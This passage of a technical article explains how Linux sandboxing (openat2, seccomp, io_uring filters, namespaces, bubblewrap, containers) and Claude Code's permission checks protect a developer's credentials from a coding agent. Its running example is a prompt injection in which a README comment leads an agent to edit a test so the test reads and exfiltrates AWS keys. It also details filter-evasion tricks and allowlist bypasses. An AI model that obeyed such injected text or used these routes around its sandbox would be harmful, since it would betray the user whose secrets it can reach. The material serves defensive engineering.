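`RESOLVE_BENEATH` also rejects harmless absolute paths such as `/home/ana/code/app/README.md`, so the agent program has to convert them to relative paths first. If a project depends on absolute links, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` may suit it better. It makes the kernel treat the workspace as the root of the filesystem for that one lookup, so an absolute link resolves inside the workspace. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks magic links too, but the Linux man-pages warn that this may change and advise programs to add `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS`.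 A separate flag, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, stops the lookup from crossing into another mount, including a bind mount.

Even operating system developers can easily get such details wrong. FreeBSD's earlier flag for the same purpose had a bug that made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one based on the Linux design.

`openat2` protects only the files the agent program opens with it. If the agent runs `cat`, then `cat` makes its own ordinary `openat` call, and the agent program has no part in the lookup.

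### Why approving a command does not limit what it reads

Many agent programs keep a list of commands that seem safe enough to run without asking. Claude Code's built-in list includes `ls`, `cat`, `head`, `grep` and `find`. Anthropic classifies these commands as read-only because they normally change nothing, but they can still expose secrets. For example, `cat` prints any file its user can open, and only the argument determines whether that file is the README or contains secret keys.

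The agent program can check the arguments as well, but they don't always name the files a command reads. A recursive `grep` over Ana's home directory reads her credentials without `.aws` appearing in the command. `find` normally lists files, but with one option it runs another program on each file, so approving every use of `find` would also approve running any program on the machine. Even if Ana allows `find` in general, Claude Code still asks her before running a `find` command that executes programs or deletes files.

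The shell makes these checks harder because it rewrites a command before running it. It fills in variables, expands wildcards and splits a line into several commands. Claude Code also splits compound commands and requires each part to match a rule. It ignores a few prefixes such as `timeout`, so a rule for a command still matches when the model adds a time limit. It does not ignore other tools that run their arguments as a command, such as `devbox run`, so a rule that allows `devbox run` followed by anything allows any program.

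Anthropic calls rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to let `curl` fetch pages only from GitHub. The rule fails to match if the model puts an option before the address, stores the address in a variable or adds an extra space. Such a failure only causes an unnecessary prompt if the rule allows a command, but it lets the command run if the rule is meant to deny it.

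A list of allowed commands that is too broad can permit every step of the theft. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* describes a flaw in Claude Code that closely matches the attempt on Ana's keys. Claude Code's list of safe commands was so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. An attacker only had to get text into the model's context, for example through a comment in a README. Version 1.0.4 fixed the flaw.

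Shorter lists help, but they can't solve the problem for an agent that writes code. Ana's rule `Read(~/.aws/**)` covers the built-in file tools, and Claude Code also applies it to `cat`, `head`, `tail` and `sed` when it recognizes them in a shell command. The rule does not apply to a Python or Node script that opens the file itself. The model can edit the failing test to read the keys, then run the test suite with a command Ana has already approved. That command is unchanged and contains no path for a rule to match.

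*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a Linux sandbox for agents' commands, reasonably treats a command's arguments only as a signal and leaves the actual limits on files to the kernel. The surrounding software can see the arguments and tighten the restrictions in response, but hostile code can get around argument checks by renaming a forbidden tool or reimplementing it. Rules on command names are still good at catching accidents. A rule against `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it, will stop a model that types exactly that by mistake, but not a script that deletes the same files.

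### Tools outside the sandbox, and questions to the user

Despite these weaknesses, Ana needs the checks in the agent program because they also cover the tools that run outside the shell sandbox, including file viewing, web requests and tools from MCP servers. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026), a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, recommends permission deny rules for any path the agent should never touch. Administrators can set these rules centrally so that users can't undo them, whereas by default users can reopen paths that the sandbox's own read settings block.

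The checks are also more dependable for a simple file tool than for a shell. A file tool takes one path and opens one file, so a careful developer can implement the check correctly with `openat2` or a similar mechanism. The agent program also has more context for each request than the kernel does. The kernel receives a path and a process, while the agent program has the tool call and the conversation and can ask the user.

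The value of asking for approval depends on whether users reject harmful commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Most commands in a coding session are harmless, and an attentive user would approve most of them, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better measure would be how often people approve a harmful command. But Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as the prompts accumulate, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

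Reading approval prompts carefully wouldn't always help, because a prompt usually shows the user the same string that the rules check. Ana has a fair chance of noticing a problem with a request to run `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, but if the request is to run the tests, she would have to read the edited test file to learn that it opens her keys.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupt the agent more often while it works. This kind of supervision may be an efficient way to catch an agent that is drifting from its task, but it is a poor defense against data theft, because an agent can read a small file and send it away in less than a second.

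Anthropic has tried to reduce the number of permission prompts. Its sandbox for shell commands cut them by 84 percent, because commands that can do little harm can run without approval. Claude Code's auto mode replaces many of the remaining prompts with a model that classifies actions as safe or unsafe. This classifier catches about 83 percent of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviors before they happen. Anthropic measured this on agents that exceed their instructions, so the rate may not hold for an attacker who words a request to look routine.

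A permission prompt also has to appear before any risky command can run. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the project's settings first. Those settings can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, so a downloaded project could run an attacker's command before the question appeared. Anthropic received three reports of similar flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the project's settings.

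When a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, Claude Code may offer to run it again outside the sandbox. By default, the command needs only the user's approval to run there. The user can turn this option off with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting, and all commands must then run inside the sandbox unless the user has explicitly exempted them.

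## Filtering system calls with seccomp

When a test file opens Ana's keys, the agent program gets no path to check, but the process running the test still has to make a system call to open the file. Seccomp, short for "secure computing", is a Linux feature that lets a process give the kernel a filter for its own system calls. The filter applies to everything the process runs, including `cat`, the test suite and any program the agent has just written. It can reliably stop the process from starting programs, but it can't block access to one particular file because the kernel doesn't give the filter the file's name.

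### How a process installs a filter

The process first sets a flag on itself called `no_new_privs`. From then on, starting a program can't give it more privileges than it already has, so `sudo`, for example, stops working. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the kernel requires the flag because a malicious filter could otherwise keep a program running as root when it should not be. Some programs run as root no matter who starts them, and give up root's powers with the system call `setuid` before doing anything risky. The filter could skip that call and report success. Only a process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, one of the broadest Linux capabilities, may install a filter without the flag.

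The process then gives the kernel the filter, a program of at most 4,096 instructions. Its language, BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), comes from tools that sort network packets. The kernel runs the filter on each system call before carrying the call out. The filter receives the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments, which are the raw numbers that the program left in the processor's registers.

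The filter returns one of eight verdicts, listed here with the highest precedence first.

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | ends the whole process |
| Kill thread | ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| Error | skips the call and returns an error number that the filter supplies |
| Notify | pauses the call and refers it to a supervisor process |
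| Trace | refers the call to an attached debugger, or fails it if there is none |
| Log | records the call, then carries it out |
| Allow | carries out the call |

A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on every call and applies the verdict listed highest in the table, so a later filter can add restrictions but can't remove any. Child processes inherit the filters, which also stay in force when a process replaces itself with another program. An agent program can therefore start a child process, install a filter there and then start the shell, so that the filter applies to every command from that shell and every program those commands start.

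The manual page includes a small program that installs a filter refusing one system call, then tries to start `whoami`, which prints the user's name. `whoami` never starts if the filter refuses `execve`, and it starts but can't print anything if the filter refuses `write`.

### What the filter receives when a program opens the keys

Suppose Ana's agent program keeps a Python process running to handle the model's file requests. Once Python has started, the process installs this filter on itself:

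```
if the architecture is not x86-64:     kill the process
if the call is execve or execveat:     fail with "Operation not permitted"
otherwise:                             allow
```

The process can no longer start another program. `openat` and `read` still work, as they must if it is to read source files. The model first asks for the project's README and then, following the hidden comment, for `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`. The filter's input for the two `openat` calls looks like this, with made-up but realistic addresses:

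| Filter input | Opening the README | Opening the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 257 (`openat`) | 257 (`openat`) |
| Architecture | x86-64 | x86-64 |
| Argument 0, starting directory | -100 (the working directory) | -100 (the working directory) |
| Argument 1, path | `0x7f2c4a10b3d0` | `0x7f2c4a10b450` |
| Argument 2, flags | `0x80000` (read-only, close on exec) | `0x80000` (read-only, close on exec) |
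| Argument 3, permissions for a new file | 0 | 0 |

The path is a string, which doesn't fit in a register, so the program puts it in memory and passes the address. The two addresses differ only because Python happened to store the strings in different places. Next time the addresses may be swapped, or Python may store both strings at the same address, one after the other, so no rule about the number in argument 1 can allow access to the README while blocking access to the keys.

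The flags are more useful because they are a plain number. A filter can refuse every `openat` call that asks for write access, which makes the process read-only. But for reading, the filter has to allow all files or none.

A seccomp filter can check even less in some newer system calls, which take their flags in a structure in memory that the filter can't read. One is `openat2`, which can keep a path lookup inside the workspace, but a filter can't tell whether it is opening a file for reading or writing. Another is `clone3`, a newer version of `clone`, the call that creates processes. evalbox's *seccomp.rs*, part of a small open-source sandbox library, checks the flags of `clone` to stop a program from creating namespaces, but blocks `clone3` entirely because the filter can't read its flags.

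Refusing all opens would protect the keys from this process, but hardly any ordinary program could start. `cat` has to open its shared libraries before it can do anything, and Python opens dozens of files. A filter this strict suits a process that has finished loading and gets its data through a pipe.

Seccomp has a built-in strict mode that permits only four system calls: `read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn`, which a program uses to return from handling a signal. Any other call ends the thread. According to the manual page, strict mode is useful for number-crunching programs that run untrusted bytecode, perhaps received over a network connection. Ana's test suite couldn't run in strict mode.

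Even in strict mode, a process can still call `read` on file descriptors it already holds, though it can't open new files. If the Python process had opened the credentials file before it entered strict mode, or inherited a descriptor for it from the agent program, it could still read the keys and write them to an open network connection. Closing unneeded descriptors before applying the restrictions prevents this. A filter can limit `read` to certain descriptor numbers, but it can't check which files those numbers refer to.

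### Why a filter may not follow the address

The kernel could in principle let a filter read the string at that address, but its developers ruled this out because the string could change after the filter checked it. A process can have several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. Suppose one thread calls `openat` with the path of the README. The filter reads the string and approves the call, and then a second thread overwrites the string with the path of the credentials file. When the kernel reads the path from memory to carry out the call, it opens that file instead of the README.

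This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race like those that affect path checks in agent programs, except that the attacker changes the string instead of the file. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, such races are common in frameworks that intercept system calls. Seccomp avoids them because its filters can't follow pointers and can evaluate only the argument values themselves. Those values are safe to check because the kernel works from its own copy of the registers, which other threads can't alter.

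Even a reliable copy of the path string would not be enough, because the filter runs before the kernel follows any symbolic links. A rule about files has to apply while the kernel resolves the path or afterward.

The seccomp documentation states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes seccomp as a tool for people who build sandboxes, and leaves policy about a program's behavior and information flow to other mechanisms. It also warns that more expressive filters could be mistaken for a complete solution.

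### Letting a supervisor decide

Since Linux 5.0, a filter can return "notify" to pass a system call to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the filter. The supervisor can do things a filter can't, such as read the file path. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the procedure, which would work as follows for Ana's keys.

1. The sandboxed process calls `openat`, and the filter returns "notify".
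2. The kernel suspends the calling thread without carrying out the call. It sends the supervisor the same data the filter had, along with the thread's ID and a unique identifier for this request.
3. The supervisor opens the process's memory through `/proc` and reads the string at the address in argument 1, which turns out to be `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`.
4. The supervisor checks that the request is still pending. The thread may have died in the meantime, and its ID may now belong to an unrelated process whose memory the supervisor has just read.
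5. The supervisor replies. It can return an error, return a made-up success value or, since Linux 5.5, let the original call continue.

The supervisor can safely return an error for the credentials file, because the call never runs. But if it approves a path and lets the call continue, the kernel reads the path from the process's memory again, and another thread can have replaced it while the first one was waiting. An attacker has far more time for this than in a race against a filter, because the supervisor has to wake up, read the memory and decide. Code in a hostile test file could request the README, swap in the path of the credentials file after the supervisor has read the original, and get the keys.

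For this reason, the manual page states that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". Letting a call continue is acceptable only when something else would block the call if its arguments changed. The mechanism is intended for carrying out operations that a process lacks the privilege to perform itself, as when a container manager mounts a disk for it. If the process asks for a harmless kind of mount that it could make by itself, the manager lets the call continue, and the kernel's normal checks still apply.

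A supervisor can avoid the race by opening the file itself instead of letting the call continue. It copies the path into its own memory, checks the copy and uses that copy to open the file. If another thread changes the original string, the change has no effect because nothing reads that string again. Since Linux 5.9, the supervisor can place the resulting file descriptor into the waiting process, and since 5.14 it can do so and answer the call in a single step. The call then returns to the sandboxed program like an ordinary successful `openat`.

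This gives Ana a rule that can distinguish her keys from the README, but it also brings back all the path problems of the agent program's own checks. The supervisor runs outside the sandbox with Ana's full access, so if it approves a symbolic link in the workspace and follows it to the keys, it will give the sandboxed program access to them. This is known as a confused deputy problem. The supervisor should open files with `openat2` and `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, or something equally strict, and it has to interpret relative paths from the sandboxed process's working directory, not its own. A signal can also interrupt the waiting call and let the program reuse the memory that held the path, so after each read the supervisor must confirm that the request is still pending before it uses what it read.

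Interception also slows the program, since every intercepted call requires a round trip through the supervisor process. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock uses a supervisor to perform network operations on the caller's behalf, but leaves decisions about paths to Landlock. That seems better when the permitted directories are known before the program starts, as they usually are for a coding agent.

If the supervisor crashes, system calls that the filter forwards to it fail with the error "Function not implemented" instead of running unchecked.

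### Mistakes that let calls past a filter

The discussion so far assumes that the filter catches every call it should. Writing such a filter is harder than it looks, mainly because Linux often offers several ways to request the same operation.

#### Call numbers and architectures

A system call's number depends on the architecture. On 64-bit x86 processors, `execve` is number 59, but 32-bit programs running on the same processors use a different numbering. If a filter blocks number 59 without checking the architecture, a program can still start other programs by switching to the 32-bit convention and using its number for `execve`. The kernel documentation calls this the biggest pitfall in using seccomp. The fix is to check the architecture code first.

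The filter on Ana's Python process checks the architecture code but still has a gap. Linux has another x86 system call convention, x32, which uses the same architecture code as ordinary 64-bit programs and differs only by one bit in the call number. On a kernel that supports x32, `execve` with that bit set wouldn't match the second line of the filter, and the third line would allow it. The filter needs another line that refuses every call number with the bit set.

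A program can also bypass a filter that checks arguments. `openat` treats its flags as a 32-bit number and ignores the upper half of the 64-bit register, but the filter receives the whole register. If a rule compares all 64 bits with a forbidden value, a program can evade it by setting any of the upper bits. The rule should compare only the lower 32 bits, which are the ones `openat` uses.

These gaps affect filters that list the calls to refuse. The manual page strongly recommends listing the calls to allow instead, so that the filter refuses any call its author didn't think of. A deny list also goes out of date when the kernel adds calls. One written before Linux 5.6 to refuse every call for opening files would have missed `openat2`, which that release added.

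Allow lists can break programs, because most programs rely on a library to choose their system calls. The standard C library on most Linux systems, glibc, switched from `open` to `openat` in version 2.26, so a list with only the older call would have stopped working after a routine update. Failures in rarely used parts of a program are hard to find by testing. The "log" verdict helps by letting developers record which calls a program makes while it runs normally. But a coding agent runs whatever compilers and test tools a project needs, and nobody can record their calls in advance. ai-jail, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, uses a deny list and allows everything else. That's probably reasonable for a filter that supports other barriers, but not for one used alone.

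#### Debuggers

Debuggers use the `ptrace` system call to control another process, and they can also use it to change that process's system calls. In older kernels, the debugger could still change a call after the filter had checked it. A program could therefore make a harmless call that passed the filter and have a second process, acting as its debugger, turn it into a forbidden one. To prevent this, developers had to block `ptrace` in their filters, which was awkward for containers where people wanted to debug programs. Cook (2016), in *[PATCH] seccomp*, proposed running the filter again after the debugger had finished. The kernel has done so since Linux 4.8, according to the manual page, though the kernel documentation still contains the old warning about `ptrace`.

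`ptrace` is still a risk on current kernels because a filter covers only the process that installed it and that process's descendants. If the sandboxed process can attach to another of Ana's programs, it can make that program open the keys, and the filter won't apply. Many Linux distributions limit which processes can be attached to by default, and a sandbox can also hide outside processes or block `ptrace` entirely.

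#### io_uring

`io_uring` is a Linux interface that lets a program put input and output requests in a queue in memory it shares with the kernel, instead of making a system call for each one. The requests can include opening a file, reading it, and connecting to another machine. The program makes one system call to set up the queue and may make others to have the kernel process the requests. A seccomp filter runs on those system calls but not on the individual requests, so a filter that refuses `openat` and allows `io_uring` still lets a program open files.

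A program can use `io_uring` to request a network connection through a queue, even if a seccomp filter refuses the usual calls for making one. Jens Axboe, who develops `io_uring`, told other kernel developers in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026) that seccomp is designed for traditional system calls, and that software such as Docker that relies on it can do little except disable `io_uring` entirely. Sandboxes for agents have had to do the same. In February 2026, Codex added rules to its Linux sandbox that deny all three `io_uring` system calls when the network is supposed to be off.

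Axboe's proposal grew into a separate kind of filter for `io_uring` requests. The *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h* shows that Linus Torvalds merged it on February 10, 2026, in time for Linux 7.0. Child processes inherit these filters, as they do seccomp filters, and can add restrictions but not remove them. The filters don't apply to queues that a process created before installing them.

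Unlike seccomp's filters, the new ones run after the kernel has copied the details of the request into its own memory, as *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support* (Axboe, 2026) explains. They can therefore examine values from a structure without any risk that another thread will change them. For a request to open a file, however, liburing's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* lists only the flags, the permissions for a new file and the restrictions on path lookup, not the path. A filter can require every request to use `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which keeps the lookup below its starting directory, but it doesn't receive the starting directory. A lookup that starts in Ana's home directory can therefore still reach `.aws/credentials`.

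### Reducing the kernel's attack surface

Seccomp filters a program's system calls to reduce how much of the kernel it can reach. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and most programs use only a fraction of them, but each one leads to kernel code that may contain a flaw. A serious flaw could let a hostile program take over the kernel and bypass every file-access rule the kernel enforces. If the filter blocks the call that leads to the flaw, the program can't exploit the flaw, even if nobody has discovered it yet.

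Sandboxes for agents generally use seccomp this way. In ai-jail, seccomp is the third layer. The first two are bubblewrap, which gives a program its own view of the filesystem, and Landlock. The seccomp filter blocks calls that load code into the kernel or restart the machine, which a coding agent should never need, and calls such as `mount` that could help a program undo the other layers. Docker's default seccomp filter for containers has a similar purpose.

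On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap to isolate files and an optional seccomp filter to block Unix domain sockets. Programs on the same machine communicate through these sockets, so blocking them stops a sandboxed command from using them to get an unrestricted program to act on its behalf.

That filter has the same limit as a filter on `openat`. The call that creates a socket takes the socket's type as a plain number, but the service's path is passed later, in a structure in memory, so the filter can only refuse all new Unix domain sockets or none. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting* describes how this affects developers who sign their commits, the saved changes in a project's history. Signing depends on a helper program that holds the private key and listens on such a socket. Adding the socket's path to Claude Code's lists of readable and writable files didn't help, because the filter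 blocked the socket before any path was checked, and the signed commit failed.

Even a well-made filter leaves the most heavily used parts of the kernel exposed. Ana's tests need `openat`, `read`, `mmap` and many other calls, so any program the agent runs can still reach a flaw in the kernel code that handles them.

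## Namespaces, mounts and container policies

Linux namespaces can protect a particular file by changing what its name leads to, whereas a seccomp filter can't because it doesn't receive the name. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares, such as the list of running processes or the file tree. If Ana's agent runs its commands in a file tree without `~/.aws`, a command can't open the credentials file, even with its exact path.

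### The eight types of namespace

A process starts in the same namespaces as its parent. It can create new ones with the system calls `clone` and `unshare`, or join existing ones with `setns`. The manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types of namespace, and a process chooses each type separately. A program can therefore run in several new namespaces and still read every file that Ana can.

| Type | What its processes get their own version of | Effect on the attempt on Ana's keys |
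|---|---|---|
| Mount | the list of mounted filesystems, and so the file tree | It can leave the keys out of the tree. |
| Network | network devices, addresses and ports | A new one has no outside connection, so a command can't send the keys itself. |
| PID | process IDs | With a fresh `/proc`, a command can't see Ana's other programs, which may hold keys in their environment variables. |
| User | user IDs, group IDs and capabilities | It hides no files, but it lets Ana create the other types without being root. |
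| IPC | some kinds of shared memory and message queues | None |
| UTS | the machine's name on the network | None |
| Cgroup | the view of the groups that Linux uses for resource limits | None |
| Time | the clocks that count from when the machine started | None |

### How a mount namespace hides a file

Linux presents all disks as one tree that starts at `/`. Mounting a filesystem attaches it to a directory in the tree, and the kernel keeps a list of these mounts. A bind mount adds an existing directory to this list at a second path.

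According to *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new mount namespace starts with a copy of the existing mount list, so `cat ~/.aws/credentials` still prints the keys. To hide them, a sandbox program has to build a new file tree without the credentials file.

1. It creates the namespace and marks every mount in it as private. Most Linux systems mark mounts as shared when they start, and a change to a shared mount in one namespace can spread to others.
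2. It mounts an empty filesystem, held in memory, to serve as the new root. This kind of filesystem is called a tmpfs.
3. It bind mounts the directories the command will need, such as `/usr` and `/home/ana/code/app`, at the same paths in the new tree.
4. It calls `pivot_root`, which makes the new tree the root and moves the old one to a directory inside it.
5. It unmounts the old root and starts the command.

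Unmounting the old tree in the last step is essential because until then, as *pivot_root(2)* describes, the whole tree, including the keys, is still there at another path.

If the edited test now tries to open `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`, the kernel starts at the new root and finds `home` and then `ana`, which exist only because the workspace lies below them. It finds no `.aws` there, so the call fails. The error is "No such file or directory" rather than "Permission denied" because the lookup never reached the file's permission bits.

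The result is the same for `cat`, a Python script, a LaTeX document or a request through `io_uring`. A symbolic link in the workspace that points to the keys also fails, because the kernel looks up the link's target in the same tree. Adding `..` components to a path doesn't lead outside the tree either, since the root's parent is the root itself.

### Two bubblewrap policies

On Linux, an ordinary user can carry out these steps with the command-line tool bubblewrap (`bwrap`). Its *README.md* describes it as "not a complete, ready-made sandbox", since the caller has to supply the policy. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, every sandbox starts from an empty root, and the options add to it in the order given.

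Ana could start the agent's shell with this read-only policy:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /home/ana/code/app /home/ana/code/app \
      --unshare-all --new-session \
      bash
```

The first line mounts Ana's entire file tree read-only. The next gives the sandbox its own device files, process information and temporary directory, and the `--bind` line makes the workspace writable again. `--unshare-all` creates every other type of namespace except time, including a network namespace with no outside connection. `--new-session` detaches the shell from her terminal, so that a hostile program can't run commands outside the sandbox by feeding keystrokes to the terminal.

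The minimal policy differs only in what it binds:

```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /home/ana/code/app /home/ana/code/app \
      --unshare-all --new-session \
      bash
```

Both commands create the same namespaces, and under both the agent can write to the workspace. They differ in how they treat the keys.

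| Action in the sandbox | Read-only policy | Minimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Save a file in the workspace | It works. | It works. |
| Add a line to `~/.bashrc`, which runs when Ana opens a shell | It fails, because the filesystem is read-only. | The line goes into a temporary file that vanishes with the sandbox. |
| Run `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | It prints the keys. | No such file |
| Open a symbolic link in the workspace that points to the keys | It prints the keys. | No such file |
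| Open a hard link in the workspace to the keys | It prints the keys. | It prints the keys. |
| Connect to an outside address | It fails. | It fails. |

The read-only policy is popular because it leaves every compiler and library where the project expects it and prevents the agent from damaging anything outside the workspace. Claude Code's default is similar. But a read-only mount only stops writes, so a command with no network access can still read the keys and return them to the model in its output.

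#### Covering the directory with the keys

Ana can repair the read-only policy by adding `--tmpfs /home/ana/.aws`, which mounts an empty directory over the real one. This option has to come after `--ro-bind / /`. If it comes first, the bind mount covers the empty directory and the keys remain readable.

A command in the sandbox may be able to create its own user namespace, where it can mount and unmount things. But the kernel locks the mounts that a less privileged namespace inherits, so a process there can't unmount them individually to expose what they cover. The kernel also locks their read-only setting.

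Covering a whole directory is safer than covering a single file. Since Linux 3.18, if a program outside the sandbox deletes or replaces a file, the kernel removes any mount on top of it, even in other namespaces. Many programs save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. If Ana covered only `credentials` and then refreshed her keys with such a program, the agent could read the new keys.

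Covers protect only the places Ana thinks of. She may remember `~/.ssh` but forget her browser's saved sessions or an old backup of her home directory, and nothing will alert her. If she forgets a directory under the minimal policy, some program fails and she finds out. The minimal policy is therefore better for protecting secrets, though it takes more work to set up.

#### Building a minimal policy that works

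*Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, a developer's blog post, includes a script that runs Claude Code in bubblewrap with about thirty bind mounts, which the developer found by trial and error. The mounts include individual files from `/etc`, a separately installed copy of Node.js and several items from the home directory. For other setups, the developer suggests running the agent under `strace`, a tool that logs system calls, to see which files the agent opens.

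The script doesn't bind in `~/.aws`, so the attempt on Ana's keys would fail. It also puts the entire agent program in the sandbox, including the built-in file tools that a sandbox around the shell doesn't cover. But the agent program needs the network connection and Claude Code's own data directory, so the sandbox has to include both. The script also binds in `~/.local`, where some programs keep login tokens. Its author accepts that the agent could leak keys stored in the project, and suggests using separate keys for each project to limit the damage.

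#### Secrets that need no path from outside

Under either policy, the agent can still read secrets that are already inside the sandbox, such as passwords in a project's `.env` file. It can also read the keys through a hard link that was in the workspace before the sandbox started, but a command inside the sandbox can't create a new link because it has no path to the original file.

Environment variables aren't part of the file tree, and bubblewrap passes them on by default. If Ana's shell stores her Amazon keys in a variable, the agent can print them with `env`. `--clearenv` removes nearly all variables, and `--setenv` can then restore the few that her tests need.

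If a process opens a file descriptor before switching to the new tree, the descriptor still works after the switch. A 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used container runtime, leaked such a descriptor and let containers reach the host's files. Linux also lets a process open a file by its handle, an identifier used instead of a path, but only if the process has the capability `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH`. By default, bubblewrap runs the command without any capabilities.

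### User namespaces and their cost

Creating a mount namespace normally requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which Ana's account doesn't have. Since Linux 3.8, however, any process may create a user namespace, in which it holds every capability. These capabilities apply only to resources that belong to the new namespace, according to *user_namespaces(7)*. The process can therefore create a mount namespace and bind directories into it, but it can't load a kernel module, set the system clock or mount a disk. bubblewrap uses these capabilities to build the file tree and drops them before it starts the command.

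A process can appear as root in its own user namespace. This doesn't change which of Ana's files it can read, because the kernel translates its user ID back to the real one before checking the permission bits. It still can't open `/etc/shadow`, which holds the machine's password hashes, but it can open Ana's keys if they are in its tree.

#### The dispute

Ubuntu, Debian and other distributions have long included a switch that turns off user namespaces for ordinary users, and people disagree about whether to use it. The case for using it is that user namespaces let every program call some kernel code that only root could reach before, when flaws in that code were of little use to anyone else. Loutfi (2023), in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, points out that this is dangerous even if user namespaces have no bugs, since an attacker needs only one bug in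 any of the interfaces they open up. She cites a Google report in which 44 percent of exploits needed user namespaces. That figure is too high to dismiss, though it may not match the share among real attacks, because the exploits came from a program that pays researchers to break the kernel.

Edera's *Kubernetes finally has user namespace support* gives a more direct measurement. From an ordinary container on kernel 6.18, the company could reach 8 of 40 kernel operations without user namespaces and 27 with them. Edera says this is because Linux limits what a capability applies to but still runs the same code the whole machine uses. Edera sells products for isolating containers and chose the 40 operations, and a reachable operation doesn't necessarily have a flaw. Still, user namespaces clearly enlarge the attack surface. Eric Biederman, a kernel developer who did much of the work on them,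 agreed with this in a 2024 mailing-list exchange, though he thought the size and seriousness of the increase were debatable.

The argument against turning off user namespaces is that sandboxes must then get these powers another way. According to a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024), bubblewrap and the Chromium browser's sandbox then have to start as root, whoever runs them. A flaw in either one could give an attacker root directly. Sandboxing therefore relies on either more kernel code or privileged helper programs, and turning user namespaces off without installing such a helper leaves programs with no sandbox of this kind.

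#### Ubuntu's compromise

Ubuntu restricts user namespaces for each program through AppArmor, a Linux security feature that attaches a profile of rules to a program. An ordinary program may create a user namespace only if its profile allows it. Loutfi argues that an exploit generally targets a specific application, so blocking that application is enough and the rest of the system can keep working. The restriction was optional at first in Ubuntu 23.10 and is on by default in 24.04.

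In 2025, the security company Qualys reported three ways around Ubuntu's user namespace restriction. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* acknowledges the underlying problem, which is that some permitted programs can run arbitrary commands, and those commands benefit from the permission. Administrators can remove the broadest profiles and turn on a setting that limits switching between profiles. Ubuntu does not count the bypasses as vulnerabilities, since they give an attacker only what most other distributions allow anyway. That is fair, but the restriction still won't reliably stop an attacker who can already run arbitrary commands, as a hijacked coding agent can.

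The restriction has had mixed results. In May 2026, it blocked one of the two flaws used by an exploit called Dirty Frag but not the other, which needed no namespace, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026). AppArmor's own kernel code has also had flaws, including a group that Ubuntu patched in 2026, as Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* reports.

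The restriction is meant to protect the kernel, but it can also leave Ana's keys exposed. Anthropic warns that on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds a profile for it. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, it shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, so the files may lose their only barrier. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.

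For an agent, much of the dispute goes away if the sandbox program can create user namespaces but the commands inside it can't. bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option does this. It sets the limit on user namespaces to one, then moves the command into a nested namespace, which uses up the allowance and leaves the command unable to raise the limit. Ana can still hide her files, and the agent's code can't reach the extra kernel interfaces by creating user namespaces. Some tests won't run, such as those that start a browser with its own sandbox.

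### What a container combines

A container applies all this at once. Ana can start one with Docker, the most familiar container program. Docker creates a mount namespace whose root is an image, which is a packaged file tree with its own copy of the system programs. The container also gets its own process IDs, network and hostname. Like the minimal bubblewrap policy, the image leaves out her home directory, but Ana doesn't have to work out which parts of `/usr` and `/etc` the tests need.

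Whether the agent can read her keys then depends on what she shares with the container. If she shares only `~/code/app`, the keys aren't visible inside it. If she shares her whole home directory for convenience, or `~/.aws` so that Amazon's tools will work, the agent can read them. Sharing the socket that controls Docker is worse, because the agent can then tell Docker to start another container with any of the host's directories in it.

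Docker adds several restrictions beyond namespaces, but only some of them affect reading.

**Linux capabilities.** Processes in a container often run as root, and by default Docker doesn't put them in a separate user namespace, so they are also root on the host. Docker limits what they can do by removing most capabilities, including `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH`, so a process can't open host files by their handles. But it keeps `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, which lets root ignore permission bits. If Ana shares a directory with the container, root in the container can read every file in it, whoever owns the file. With a user namespace, root in the container would be an unprivileged user on the host. iximiuz Labs judges that this softens the effects of configuration mistakes and runtime flaws, but may make kernel flaws easier to reach.

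**Resource limits.** Control groups, or cgroups, cap how much memory and processor time a container uses and how many processes it starts. They stop a runaway test from freezing Ana's laptop, but they don't protect her keys from being read, since reading a short text file takes almost no resources.

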